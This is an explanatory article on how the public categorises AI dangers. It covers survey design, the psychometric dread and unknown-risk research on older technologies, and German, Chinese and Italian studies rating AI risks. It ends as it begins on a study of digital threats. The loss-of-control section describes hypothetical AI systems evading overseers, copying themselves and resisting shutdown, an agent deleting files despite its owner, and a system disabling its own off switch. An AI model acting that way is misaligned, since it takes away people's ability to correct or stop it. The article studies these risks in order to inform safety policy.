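# How the public sorts the dangers of AI, and what that means for support for safety policy

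## What kinds of AI danger are there, and how is public opinion about them measured?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that usually needs human intelligence, such as translating a letter, reading an X-ray or driving a car. Research on public perceptions of AI risk examines what non-specialists think could go wrong with AI, how likely and how serious they think it is, and what they want governments and companies to do about it. Psychologists, political scientists and polling organisations do most of this research, mainly with surveys. Their findings depend a good deal on how they divide the dangers into categories and how they ask about them.

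### Four names for the danger

Misuse means using an AI system for a harmful purpose. The everyday cases are scams, blackmail and fake sexual images of real people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, treats all three as well documented. The catastrophic case is a novice making a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. In 2025 several AI developers put extra safeguards on new models because they could not rule that out.

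An accident is harm that nobody intended, from an AI system that fails or that people use in good faith. A small accident might involve a chatbot that describes a discount for bereaved passengers that does not exist, leading somebody to buy a ticket. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a larger one, in which an AI running a power grid lacks the information that a transmission line needs maintenance and burns it out, causing a power cut. The same mistake would be a catastrophe if it cut off a whole country's electricity and shut down its hospitals.

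Malice is an intent to harm, either held by the person using the AI or ascribed to the AI itself. Someone who uses AI to fake humiliating pictures of a former partner is malicious. But a user might also see malice in the early chatbot that produced the message "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody had intended such output. The catastrophic version, familiar from films, is an AI that sets out to exterminate humanity. Survey researchers can leave open the hard question of whether a machine can really wish anyone ill, because it is enough for their purposes that some people think it can.

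Loss of control means that AI systems act in ways humans can no longer direct, correct or stop. A small example is an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself instead of only producing text) that keeps deleting files while its owner tries to stop it. In the catastrophic case, a system evades its overseers, copies itself to other machines and resists every attempt to shut it down, and humanity is sidelined or goes extinct. Experts disagree sharply about how plausible such a catastrophe is.

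They also disagree about what the term covers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it only for situations where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, so the deleted files would not count. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the existing definitions, found that they varied widely, and proposed three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. If a survey question mentions "losing control of AI" without defining it, respondents could have any of these in mind.

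### Who causes the harm, and does anyone intend it?

The four names overlap because they mix the question of whether a human or an AI causes the harm with the question of whether the harm is intentional. "Misuse" means that a human causes harm on purpose. "Accident" means the harm is unintentional and "malice" means it is intentional, but either could come from a human or an AI. "Loss of control" describes an outcome, so it leaves both questions open.

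The AI Risk Repository, a public database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), treats the two questions separately. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024, *The AI Risk Repository*) extracted 1,612 descriptions of risk from 65 published classifications. They coded 1,390 of these by entity (whether a human or an AI makes the decision or takes the action that causes the risk), intent, and timing (before or after the system goes into use). The other 222 gave too little information or did not fit their definition of risk. Without timing, entity and intent form a two-by-two table. Its percentages are sums of the shares in the published breakdown.

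| | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|
| A human causes it | Misuse, with malice in the user: a fraudster fakes a voice on the phone. About 23% of risks | Accident through human error: a developer trains a system on incomplete data. About 11% |
| An AI causes it | Malice as people ascribe it to an AI: a system deceives its overseers in order to do harm. About 8% | Accident through system failure: a self-driving car misreads the road. About 21% |

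The whole left-hand column describes malice. A respondent who tells a pollster that she is afraid of AI "being used for evil" or "turning evil" is therefore talking about intent in both cases, but the culprits differ, and presumably so do the remedies. The percentages add up to only 63 because the other coded risks had an unclear or mixed cause or intent, and they are approximate because the published breakdown leaves out very small cells. They also measure how often experts write about a kind of risk, not how often it happens. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which applies the same coding to reported incidents, classified 51% of them as intentional, compared with 34% of the risks in the experts' classifications. The database keeps growing, and by March 2026 *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) included 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

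The left-hand column needs a caveat because Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", which does not require malice. A system that disables its own off switch to finish a task would qualify even if it had no hostility toward anyone. Shah and colleagues similarly define misalignment as cases where the AI "knowingly" causes harm against its developer's intent, and they acknowledge that they use "knowingly" very broadly. The public may not use the word that way. A respondent who hears that an AI "chose" to hurt someone could easily think it acted out of hatred, when an engineer would think its goal was badly specified.

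Loss of control can start almost anywhere in the table. Someone could deliberately build a system to escape oversight, or a system could come to pursue goals its makers never wanted. People could also hand over one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason, until they depend on AI too heavily to take the decisions back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this last route passive loss of control and distinguishes it from the active kind. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks.

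### Harm without a culprit

Diffuse social harms come from widespread ordinary use of AI, with no single culprit or failure, and none of the four names fits them. For example, an illustrator might lose her living because thousands of firms now use image generators as the makers intended. Nobody misused the software or wished her harm, no system failed, and any of those firms could switch the software off tomorrow. Lost skills, loneliness among heavy users of companion chatbots and the slow erosion of privacy can come about in the same way.

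Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, made the best-known argument for such a category. Analysts at the time mostly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the system or the system that misbehaved, and they added a third perspective, which they called structural. They used the example of European railways before the First World War. On one reading of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, so the railways made war more likely even though they worked as planned. A cause is structural if a change in one agent's behaviour would not have removed much of the risk. This idea is broader than diffuse social harm because it also includes arms races and nuclear crises.

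Some accidents that seem simple look more complicated on the structural view. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an over-sensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors'. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Nobody intended the death, so it counts as an accident, but not a blameless one. In the discussion under an online post called *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), one commenter placed negligence between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the Google DeepMind paper, replied that the word "accident" often implies blame already: people call the Boeing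 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Survey respondents probably also differ on whether an accident can be someone's fault, which is a reason to describe a case to them instead of using a label.

### Five ways to ask

The most common method is to give people a fixed list of dangers and have them rate each one, for example on how likely it is or how much it worries them. The ratings show how concerned people are about each danger and whether people who worry about one also worry about another. Researchers can then use factor analysis, a statistical method that finds a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated ratings. Ratings are poor at showing priorities, because respondents can rate every danger "very worrying".

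Forced choice means making people pick one option, for example "which worries you more, people misusing AI or AI acting on its own?" It does bring out priorities. What it hides is the level: someone whom both prospects terrify and someone who shrugs at both can give the same answer. (Pollsters sometimes use "forced choice" for something else, a yes-or-no answer to every item on a list. Pew Research Center (2019) used it in that sense when it randomly gave half of 4,581 US adults such questions and the other half a list on which to tick all that applied.)

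Open questions let people answer in their own words, so they are the only one of these methods that can reveal a fear the researcher had not thought of. But an answer shows only what came to mind, and a person who does not mention biological weapons may still be very afraid of them. Pew Research Center (2025) compared open and closed versions of a question about political issues and found that people were more likely to choose an issue from a list than to volunteer it. People also skip open questions more often. Someone then has to sort the answers into categories, and "robots taking over" might go under malice, loss of control or even lost jobs.

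In a scenario study, respondents read a short description of a particular event and judge how bad it was, who is to blame, and what should follow. This avoids vague words like "accident", but the answers are specific to that scenario. If people harshly blame a hospital for a faulty diagnostic AI, for example, their answers may reflect how they feel about hospitals rather than about AI.

Unlike all of these, randomised experiments can show cause and effect. The researcher gives random groups different versions of a text or question, so any difference in their answers beyond chance comes from the difference in the versions. In a framing experiment, the versions describe the same issue differently. If 70% of respondents support safety tests for AI, for example, that shows only that a majority supports them. If worried people support the tests more than calm people do, that is a correlation,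 and distrust of companies may explain both the worry and the support. But if a random half of respondents first reads about an AI cyberattack, and their support is then five points higher than the other half's, the reading caused the increase. The effect may still be gone within a week, and people outside the study will not have read that text.

### A fixed list from 2018

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 US adults about AI. Each respondent saw five "governance challenges" drawn at random from a list of thirteen, and estimated how likely each was to affect large numbers of people in the United States within ten years. The *Topline questionnaire* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) gives the full wording.

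The list includes misuse (cyberattacks and fake content online), accidents (biased hiring software, wrong diagnoses, unsafe driverless cars and failures of critical systems), a diffuse social harm (unemployment through automation) and a structural risk (a US–China arms race). Other items, such as surveillance and autonomous weapons, fit more than one category. But no item describes an AI that intends harm. The closest is "value alignment", which describes AI systems that "unintentionally make decisions that go against the values of its human users". Respondents who mainly feared a hostile AI had no item for that fear, so the results could not have shown it, however common it was. The list was no worse than others of its time, and it matches the division into misuse, accident and structure that Dafoe and Zwetsloot published a few months later, which also has no category for a hostile AI.

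The items that were on the list are also hard to compare. Surveillance was rated more than 60% likely to affect many Americans by 58.5% of respondents, and critical system failures by 37.2%. This gap may reflect the severity of the events described rather than a greater fear of misuse than of accidents. The item on system failures mentioned a worry that such failures could kill a tenth of humanity or more, while the surveillance item mentioned violations of privacy, which people may have thought more likely because they are milder. Driverless cars, an accident item with a modest harm, got 51.7%. The answers also measure perceived likelihood rather than worry, and a person can think mass surveillance nearly certain and not mind it much.

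Elsewhere in the survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked about AI as one of fifteen global risks and described it as "intended or unintended consequences" that cause widespread harm. Respondents thinking of terrorists, faulty software or a robot revolt would therefore all have been rating the same item.

### Who answers, and how readily they agree

Strictly, a representative sample is one drawn at random, so that every member of the population has a known chance of selection. If a share p of a random sample of n people give some answer, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 2,000 people and an even split, that is 2.2 percentage points. Each respondent in 2018 saw only five of the thirteen items, so each item had between 738 and 807 answers and a margin of about 3.5 points. Surveillance (58.5%) and data privacy (56.4%) are therefore too close to rank, but the gap between surveillance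 and critical system failures is far too large to be due to chance.

Many surveys, though, use opt-in samples of people who signed up for an online panel, often for small rewards. Researchers weight the answers, counting some people more and others less until the sample matches the population on characteristics such as age, sex and education, and they often call the result representative as well. Weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody measured. People who fill in web surveys for money may well know more about AI and use it more than other people do, and that could shift their answers about it by more than any margin of error. The margin of error accounts only for chance variation in random sampling, not for who joined the panel or for a badly worded question.

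Acquiescence, which Lelkes and Weiss (2015) describe in *Much ado about acquiescence* as the tendency to agree with questions regardless of their content, matters a great deal for questions about danger and regulation. Zhang and Dafoe's survey showed random groups one of three statements: that AI, or robots, or both "require careful management". Agreement was 84% for AI and about 82% for the other two, so the choice of word made no clear difference. That comparison is sound because people who habitually agree should be about equally common in all three groups. The high level of agreement is much less reliable, because no group saw the opposite statement, that AI needs no special management, and we can't tell how many of the 84% would have agreed with that too.

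## How do people sort the dangers of older technologies?

In the 1970s, long before anyone polled the public about AI, psychologists founded the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on many qualities and researchers look for patterns behind the ratings. Its two main terms are dread risk and unknown risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) note in *What makes risk acceptable?* that hundreds of later studies have used these terms, on subjects from avian flu to genetically modified food.

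The work began as a reply to Chauncey Starr, who in 1969 tried to calculate how much risk a society will accept. Starr assumed that trial and error had already brought risks and benefits into roughly the right balance, so statistics on existing industries and pastimes would reveal what people find acceptable. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein summarise his two conclusions in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. The first is that acceptable risk grows with the cube of the benefit, so people will accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. The second is that people will accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, like skiing, than from involuntary hazards, like food preservatives, if the benefits are equal.

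Starr's assumption is questionable, since a risk can persist because nobody has noticed it or because the people who bear it have no say. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues therefore asked people directly.

### Thirty hazards and nine qualities

Their 1978 study in Oregon had 76 participants from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation. Each judged the same 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power.

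Some participants first ranked the 30 items by risk, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the others in proportion, so an item scored 200 was twenty times as risky as the lowest. Other participants did the same for benefit to society, ignoring the risks. Everyone then judged whether each item's present level of risk was acceptable, or else how many times safer it should be or riskier it could be. The researchers admitted in the instructions that this was "a difficult, if not impossible, task", and compared it to voting on nuclear power or handguns without all the facts.

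Finally, participants rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows it
- how far skill or care can prevent harm
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel a gut-level dread
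- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Participants judged that an item should be safer in half of cases, that its risk was about right in 40%, and that it could be riskier in 10%. Perceived risk had no clear relation to perceived benefit, but acceptable risk had a moderate one. The researchers calculated acceptable risk by dividing an item's risk score by the number of times safer people wanted it to be. If an item scored 60 and people wanted it to be three times safer, its acceptable level was 20. The correlation between acceptable risk and benefit, which measures how closely they move together on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.42 in one group and 0.31 in the other. So Starr seemed to be right that people tolerate more risk from useful things. He had also singled out voluntariness, and later work in the same tradition found that control, familiarity, fairness and the chance of catastrophe affect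 what people accept too.

### How factor analysis turns ratings into a map

Many of the nine ratings overlapped. For example, people who thought a risk was voluntary usually also thought it was controllable and well known. Factor analysis reduces overlapping ratings to a few dimensions. The following table illustrates this with invented ratings, where 7 means that the quality applies fully.

| Invented example | Catastrophic | Uncontrollable | New | Delayed |
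|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old dam | 7 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Ladder | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| New sweetener | 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Virus laboratory | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Ratings of "catastrophic" and "uncontrollable" rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.92, and so do ratings of "new" and "delayed". The two pairs are nearly unrelated to each other, with all the correlations between them within 0.04 of zero. A factor analysis can therefore replace the four columns with two scales, here the average of each pair, and keep about 96% of the variation in the table. The dam scores 6.5 on the first scale and 1.5 on the second, the sweetener 1.5 and 6.5, the laboratory 6.5 on both and the ladder 1.5 on both. Plotting each hazard's two scores as a point gives a map of the hazards.

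An original quality's loading on a new scale is the correlation between the two. "Catastrophic" has a loading of 0.98 on the first scale and zero on the second. The share of the variation that a scale explains is the average of its squared loadings, which is 48% for each scale here.

Two steps need human judgement. The calculation doesn't name the scales, so a researcher looks at the loadings and chooses a suitable name for each one. The researcher can also rotate the axes of the map without moving the points, and usually picks the angle that is easiest to interpret.

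In the 1978 data, two factors explained 80% of the variation in the average ratings. The first explained 59% and combined how new, involuntary, delayed, uncontrollable and poorly understood a risk was. The second explained 21% and mostly reflected whether a mishap would be fatal, which had a loading of 0.91. Dread loaded on both factors, slightly more on the first (0.67) than on the second (0.60). Fischhoff and colleagues called the factors "technological risk" and "severity". The names "unknown risk" and "dread risk" came into use later, and which qualities belonged to which factor varied somewhat from study to study.

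### Dread risk and unknown risk

Slovic presented the best-known version of the map in the journal *Science* in 1987. *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits* (Gregory and Mendelsohn, 1993) describes the larger survey behind it, in which 175 people rated 90 hazards on 18 qualities. The horizontal axis is dread risk, which is high for hazards that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal, catastrophic, hard to reduce, getting worse, dangerous to future generations, and unfair because the people who bear the risk are not the ones who benefit. The vertical axis is unknown risk, which is high for hazards that are new, invisible, delayed in their effects, and poorly understood by science and by the people exposed.

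People dreaded nuclear reactor accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology, and considered them poorly understood. They also dreaded nerve gas, large dams and commercial aviation, but found them familiar. They considered microwave ovens, antibiotics and water chlorination poorly understood but dreaded them little. Bicycles, power mowers and cars were familiar and little dreaded, although cars kill a great many people.

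A hazard's place on this map predicted quite well what people wanted done about it. Dread mattered most, according to Slovic and colleagues. The more dreaded a hazard was, the riskier people thought it was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the more they favoured strict regulation to reduce it. This correlation is across hazards, so it shows that people wanted stricter rules for reactors than for bicycles, but not whether people who dread reactors want stricter rules for them than people who dread them less.

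Experts used the word "risk" differently from laypeople. In *Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979), League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, members of a business club ranked it eighth, and experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' risk scores correlated at 0.92 with technical estimates of annual deaths from each hazard, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the three lay groups. Ignorance of the death tolls explains little of this gap, because laypeople gave estimates fairly close to the technical ones when researchers asked specifically about annual deaths.

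Much of the disagreement about nuclear power was over how bad a disastrous year could be. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year turned out disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official US study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later cancers, and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any given year. Respondents saw nuclear power as more catastrophic, more dreaded and less familiar than X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, or other power stations.

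Gregory and Mendelsohn examined dread and perceived risk separately by reanalysing the average ratings of 84 of the 90 hazards with regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. People gave higher risk ratings, but not higher dread ratings, to hazards they expected to kill more people. Reducing deaths from a technology may therefore do little to make people dread it less. Voluntariness and newness did little to improve predictions of dread or risk once the other factors were included. Both had some effect when entered alone, perhaps because they were correlated with other factors, such as unfairness or a lack of personal benefit.

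Unknown risk seems to matter most after an accident. Slovic and colleagues asked 78 students to imagine accidents that killed one or two people and to rate how far each would serve as a warning of similar or worse accidents to come. These ratings correlated at 0.58 with a hazard's dread score, at 0.71 with its unknown score, and at 0.92 with the two combined. In another of their studies, 21 women judged ten imaginary accidents. They wanted more effort to prevent a repeat when an accident revealed something new about a danger, and the number of deaths made no difference. A bus that skids on ice and kills 27 people reveals little about buses, whereas a partial meltdown that kills one person suggests that nobody fully understands the reactor. Both groups were small, but the finding fits the reaction to the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident, which killed nobody at the time but still led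 to stricter regulation.

### What held and what moved

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study in August 2013, with the same 30 items and nearly the same wording. They recruited 83 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and dropped eight who were clearly not reading the instructions. Of the 75 who remained, 33 began with risks and 42 with benefits.

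The order of the hazards had hardly changed in 35 years. The old and new rankings correlated at 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit, and handguns, nuclear power and smoking were at the top of the new risk list. Two factors again explained most of the variation in the nine qualities, 84% in total. But the second factor's share had grown from 21% to 37%, and the factor now included a lack of control and, less strongly, involuntariness. The new result is closer to the 1987 description of dread risk than the original result was.

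Some hazards had moved on the map. Nuclear power, once extreme on both dimensions, had dropped to tenth of the 30 on unknown risk, though people still dreaded it. Vaccinations had risen on both dimensions, as had school and college football. The share of judgements that an item should be safer had fallen from 50% to 26%. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that many of these activities really had become safer and more familiar, but say their study cannot show this. The participants may also have been different kinds of people. Both samples were small, non-random and left-leaning (52% of the 2013 group were Democrats, compared with 31% of the country).

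Two results from 2013 complicate the idea that fear of a hazard leads to demands for action. People judged hazards with high unknown scores to be *less* risky, and this effect was about as strong as the opposite effect of dread. This fits with the high risk scores they gave to some familiar hazards, such as handguns and smoking. More surprisingly, the correlation between perceived risk and the wish to reduce risk, which had been 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups of 1978, was only 0.25 and 0.19 in 2013, too low to distinguish from zero in a list of 30 items. But on average, the participants who had rated risks wanted skiing and police work to be twelve times safer, while they were content with the current risks of smoking and handguns. It is hard to believe that any group of Americans holds these views, so the weak correlation should count for little until another study replicates it.

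In a larger study from Poland, *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey, 2025), 382 people recruited through Prolific, an online research panel, rated 24 items. Nine of the items were new and related to contemporary concerns. The abstract lists global warming and fake news on the internet as examples and does not mention AI. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey found the same two factors in the averaged ratings, even with the new hazards included, but only "modest support" for them in the ratings of individual people.

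### Why useful things seem safer

The averages from 1978 and 2013 show no relation between risk and benefit, although one might expect dangerous things to be useful on the whole, since societies have less reason to keep them if they do nobody any good. But when Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey looked at individual ratings, they found that the more benefit people saw in something, the less risk they saw in it, and this relation was very strong.

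The difference may come partly from how the studies were designed. In the two earlier studies, each participant rated either risks or benefits, so nobody's rating of one could influence their rating of the other. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey had everyone rate both. This let them see the link between the same person's ratings of risks and benefits, although people who answer both questions in one sitting may also try to sound consistent.

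Gregory and Mendelsohn had found a weaker version of the relation in averaged ratings. With other factors held constant, hazards that gave people pleasure got lower ratings for both dread and risk. Hazards that benefited the economy also got lower ratings, but the effect was weaker. Pleasure reduced perceived risk much more for technologies than for products or activities. Gregory and Mendelsohn concluded that people's risk ratings are something like net figures, with the benefits already subtracted.

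Another explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people base specific judgements about a thing on their general feeling about it. Someone who likes cars will then think them both useful and fairly safe, without weighing the benefits against the risks. The review *Socio-psychological determinants of public acceptance of technologies* uses pesticides as an example of feeling and calculation leading to different judgements. Pesticides have helped to feed the world, but the public mainly associates them with negative emotions.

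The correlations fit both explanations. Under either one, asking people how risky a technology is also partly measures whether they like it. But the relationship does not hold for everyone. A 1983 study that Slovic and colleagues describe grouped people by how they judged a set of hazards. Some saw beneficial activities as safe and useless ones as dangerous. Others saw a trade-off, judging certain activities to be both risky and highly beneficial and the rest to be neither.

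### Averages hide individuals

Most of the numbers so far come from averages. Researchers average everyone's rating of, say, how much dread handguns cause, and then look for patterns among the averages. This removes a lot of noise, but it can also make people seem far more orderly than they are.

Averaging ratings across people can greatly raise the correlation between dread and perceived risk. Suppose that the two agree perfectly about the real differences between hazards, but that each person's ratings also contain quirks and slips with four times the variance of those differences (variance is the usual measure of how widely numbers spread). For one person, the correlation between the two sets of ratings will be about 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. Averaging over 100 people divides the variance of the quirks and slips by 100, and the correlation rises to about 1/(1 + 0.04), or 0.96. Both figures are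 correct, but a reader who sees only the second will think that dread almost entirely determines how risky a hazard seems to individual people.

A correlation across hazards also differs from a correlation across people. Slovic and colleagues compared the two using ratings from 95 laypeople. They first correlated the average perceived risk of 30 hazards with the hazards' other average ratings. Then, for each hazard, they checked whether people who gave it a higher rating for dread, for instance, also thought it riskier.

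| Correlation with perceived risk | Across hazards, using averages | Across people, mean of 30 hazards | Across people, nuclear power | Across people, bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Mishaps likely to be fatal | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Catastrophic potential | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Voluntary | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Wish to reduce the risk | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

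Dread predicts which hazards seem risky well, but it is a poor predictor of which people find a given hazard risky. The relationship in the last row holds up better across people, since those who thought a hazard riskier than others did usually also wanted more done about it, even when the hazard was a bicycle. The correlations across people are the relevant ones for finding out who supports rules for a particular technology.

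The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued for years that averaging had made the psychometric paradigm look much more successful than it was, and that the qualities it measures explain only a modest part of the differences between individuals.

Slovic and colleagues had foreseen much of this. They answered that careless ratings and differences in how people use a seven-point scale weaken correlations between individuals. And if everyone dreads nuclear power equally, dread cannot correlate with anything across people, even if it is why they all consider nuclear power risky. Slovic and colleagues also cited a study in which Gerald Gardner and colleagues questioned 367 people about nuclear power, including environmentalists, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers, and found many of the same relations as in the averages. But Gardner and colleagues had chosen these groups because their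 opinions differed, which tends to produce stronger correlations than sampling ordinary citizens would. Slovic and colleagues claimed only modest support for applying the theory to individuals, as Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey did four decades later.

### The researchers choose the qualities

A factor analysis can only find patterns in the answers to questions that researchers chose to ask. Sjöberg thought they had left out an important quality, whether a technology seems to interfere with nature, which could matter a good deal for genetically modified food.

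Conversely, a question can prompt a concern that people would not have raised themselves. In Gregory and Mendelsohn's analysis, the threat to future generations predicted perceived risk better than any other factor, including the expected number of deaths. Yet when Timothy Earle and Michael Lindell let people describe the dangers of industrial plants in their own words, nobody mentioned future generations. Perhaps people care about future generations once reminded of them, or perhaps they give a high rating because a lower one would look bad.

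Asking different questions can produce different dimensions. *An integrative framework for mapping the psychological landscape of risk perception* reports a study in which 973 people rated consumer products on 11 qualities, including usefulness, blame, and whose job it is to prevent harm. The average ratings for 54 products formed three dimensions: benefits, dread and individual responsibility. Dread appeared again, but unknown risk did not. Familiarity became part of the benefits dimension, while blame, control and responsibility formed the third. Consumer products are a narrower range of hazards than a set that includes nerve gas, so the change may be due to the hazards as well as the questions.

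Some critics objected to this whole approach. Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1982 that psychologists were studying what goes on in people's heads and ignoring the social processes that determine which risks a society fears. Harry Otway and Kerry Thomas argued in the same year that disputes about risk are really about who gets to decide and who bears the harm. Slovic and colleagues replied that knowing how people think about risk can inform policy without settling every question. That is reasonable, but if people oppose a reactor because they distrust the company that runs it, a questionnaire without a question about trust will show only that they find reactors risky.

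Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky tested two ways of having people compare the same 18 causes of death. When people rated the causes on a supplied set of qualities, their ratings produced a map much like the earlier ones. But when asked only how similar the causes were to one another, people judged homicide, war and terrorism to be alike, even though homicide has a very different profile from the other two on the usual scales. These similarity ratings produced separate clusters for violent acts, accidents, natural hazards, diseases and technological disasters. People evidently put deliberately inflicted deaths in a class of their own, and neither the nine qualities of 1978 nor the 18 behind Slovic's map included intent.

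## Where does AI fall among other hazards?

The hazard maps of the 1970s and 1980s did not include AI, but researchers have since applied the same rating methods to it. Some have had people rate many possible uses and effects of AI, which shows how these compare with one another. Others have had people rate AI alongside different threats, which is needed to tell whether people find AI more dreadful or more mysterious than those threats.

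### Seventy-one statements about AI

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) used 71 short statements about what AI might do or cause within ten years, from "promotes innovation" to "destroys humanity". The 1,100 participants came from an online panel in Germany and resembled the population in age, gender and education. Each rated a random 15 statements, so each statement got about 230 ratings. Participants judged how likely each outcome was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it was overall. They also rated the harm to society, but the researchers left those ratings out because they correlated so closely with personal risk (0.93).

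The scales run from −100 to +100, with zero as neutral.

| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +68 | +68 | −27 | −66 |
| supervises our private life | +56 | +67 | −28 | −51 |
| determines warfare | +24 | +66 | −23 | −51 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18 | +57 | −24 | −46 |
| destroys many jobs | +46 | +49 | −14 | −34 |
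| destroys humanity | −20 | +42 | −29 | −43 |
| independently drives automobiles | +69 | +36 | +22 | +4 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | +47 | +21 | +32 | +16 |

People rated criminal misuse the riskiest of the 71 statements and disliked it the most. Surveillance of private life and AI-run warfare came close behind, and loss of control was about ten points below criminal misuse on risk. An average of 230 ratings has a margin of error of roughly seven points here, so the top three are too close to rank. Even the gap between criminal misuse and loss of control is barely larger than chance could produce. The two differ more clearly in how likely people thought they were. People confidently expected criminals to misuse AI, but leaned only slightly towards expecting humans to lose control of it.

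Some of the risk ratings are hard to explain. Participants rated AI that destroys humanity at +42, well below AI that administers justice, at +65. They thought AI judges even less likely than extinction, so perceived likelihood doesn't seem to explain the gap. The statement that AI "threatens my private future" got only +14, although it explicitly describes a personal threat. Perhaps some participants rated how dangerous the technology was and others how bad the outcome would be. A single statement's risk score is weak evidence of how dangerous people consider what it describes.

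Brauner and colleagues then used regression to predict a statement's overall value (V) from its risk (R) and benefit (B). With the ratings written as fractions, so that +68 becomes 0.68, they got:

V = 0.012 − 0.490R + 0.672B + 0.138RB

The last term, which lets the effect of risk depend on benefit, was too small to distinguish from zero. If we ignore it, a statement that people rate ten points riskier than another but equally useful will have a value about five points lower, and one they rate ten points more useful but equally risky will have a value about seven points higher. (The abstract gives slightly different weights, −0.504 for risk and +0.710 for benefit.) Likelihood had no clear relation to value.

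The equation accounts for 96.5% of the differences between statements in overall value. This figure is high partly because averaging over 230 people removes most individual quirks, and because "useful" and "positive" are nearly the same question. The equation's predictions for surveillance and loss of control are within three points of the real ratings, but it predicts −53 for criminal misuse, which people rated −66. People disliked criminal misuse more than its risk and uselessness can explain. They may object to the criminal's intent itself, or they may have reacted to the words "misused" and "criminals" in the statement.

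Participants who saw more risk in AI usually saw less benefit in it. The correlation between perceived risk and benefit was −0.52 across statements and −0.64 across people. Everyone answered both questions in one sitting, which may have strengthened the link. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* (2024), which compares the public with academic AI experts, describes this inverse relation as consistent across fields such as nuclear energy and gene technology.

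### The same statements in Germany and China

For *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), the same team put the 71 statements to 60 people from China and 52 from Germany. They recruited participants through friends, colleagues and relatives, and most were young and well educated. The larger German sample of 1,100 is a useful check on the results.

| | China, 60 people | Germany, 52 people | Germany, 1,100 people |
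|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | +3.5 | +18.4 | +34.7 |
| Average benefit | +21.5 | +7.1 | −5.2 |
| Average overall value | +19.7 | −11.9 | −19.7 |
| Weight of risk in overall value | −0.46 | −0.34 | −0.49 |
| Weight of benefit in overall value | +0.48 | +0.72 | +0.67 |

Brauner and colleagues concluded from the two small groups that Chinese participants weighed risks and benefits about equally, while Germans paid more attention to benefits. Results from the large German group cast doubt on the conclusion about Germans, because risk carried at least as much weight there as in the Chinese group. The difference in average risk between the countries also looks unreliable, since the two German groups were 16 points apart and the small German group was only 15 points from the Chinese one. The difference in overall value is more convincing. The Chinese group was over 30 points more positive than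 either German group.

Results for single statements in this study are very unreliable, since each rests on about a dozen ratings per country. Everyone in the Chinese group who rated criminal misuse gave it the highest possible risk, for an average of +100, while the small German group averaged +40. For loss of control, the German average was higher, at +70 compared with +7 in China. Brauner and colleagues advise caution about individual statements.

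### AI next to malware and phishing

Unlike the previous two studies, *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) used the dimensions of dread risk and unknown risk and included threats other than AI. In April 2025, 300 Italian workers, about half of them in the IT sector, rated seven digital threats from 1 to 7. One of the threats was generative AI, which produces text, images or video.

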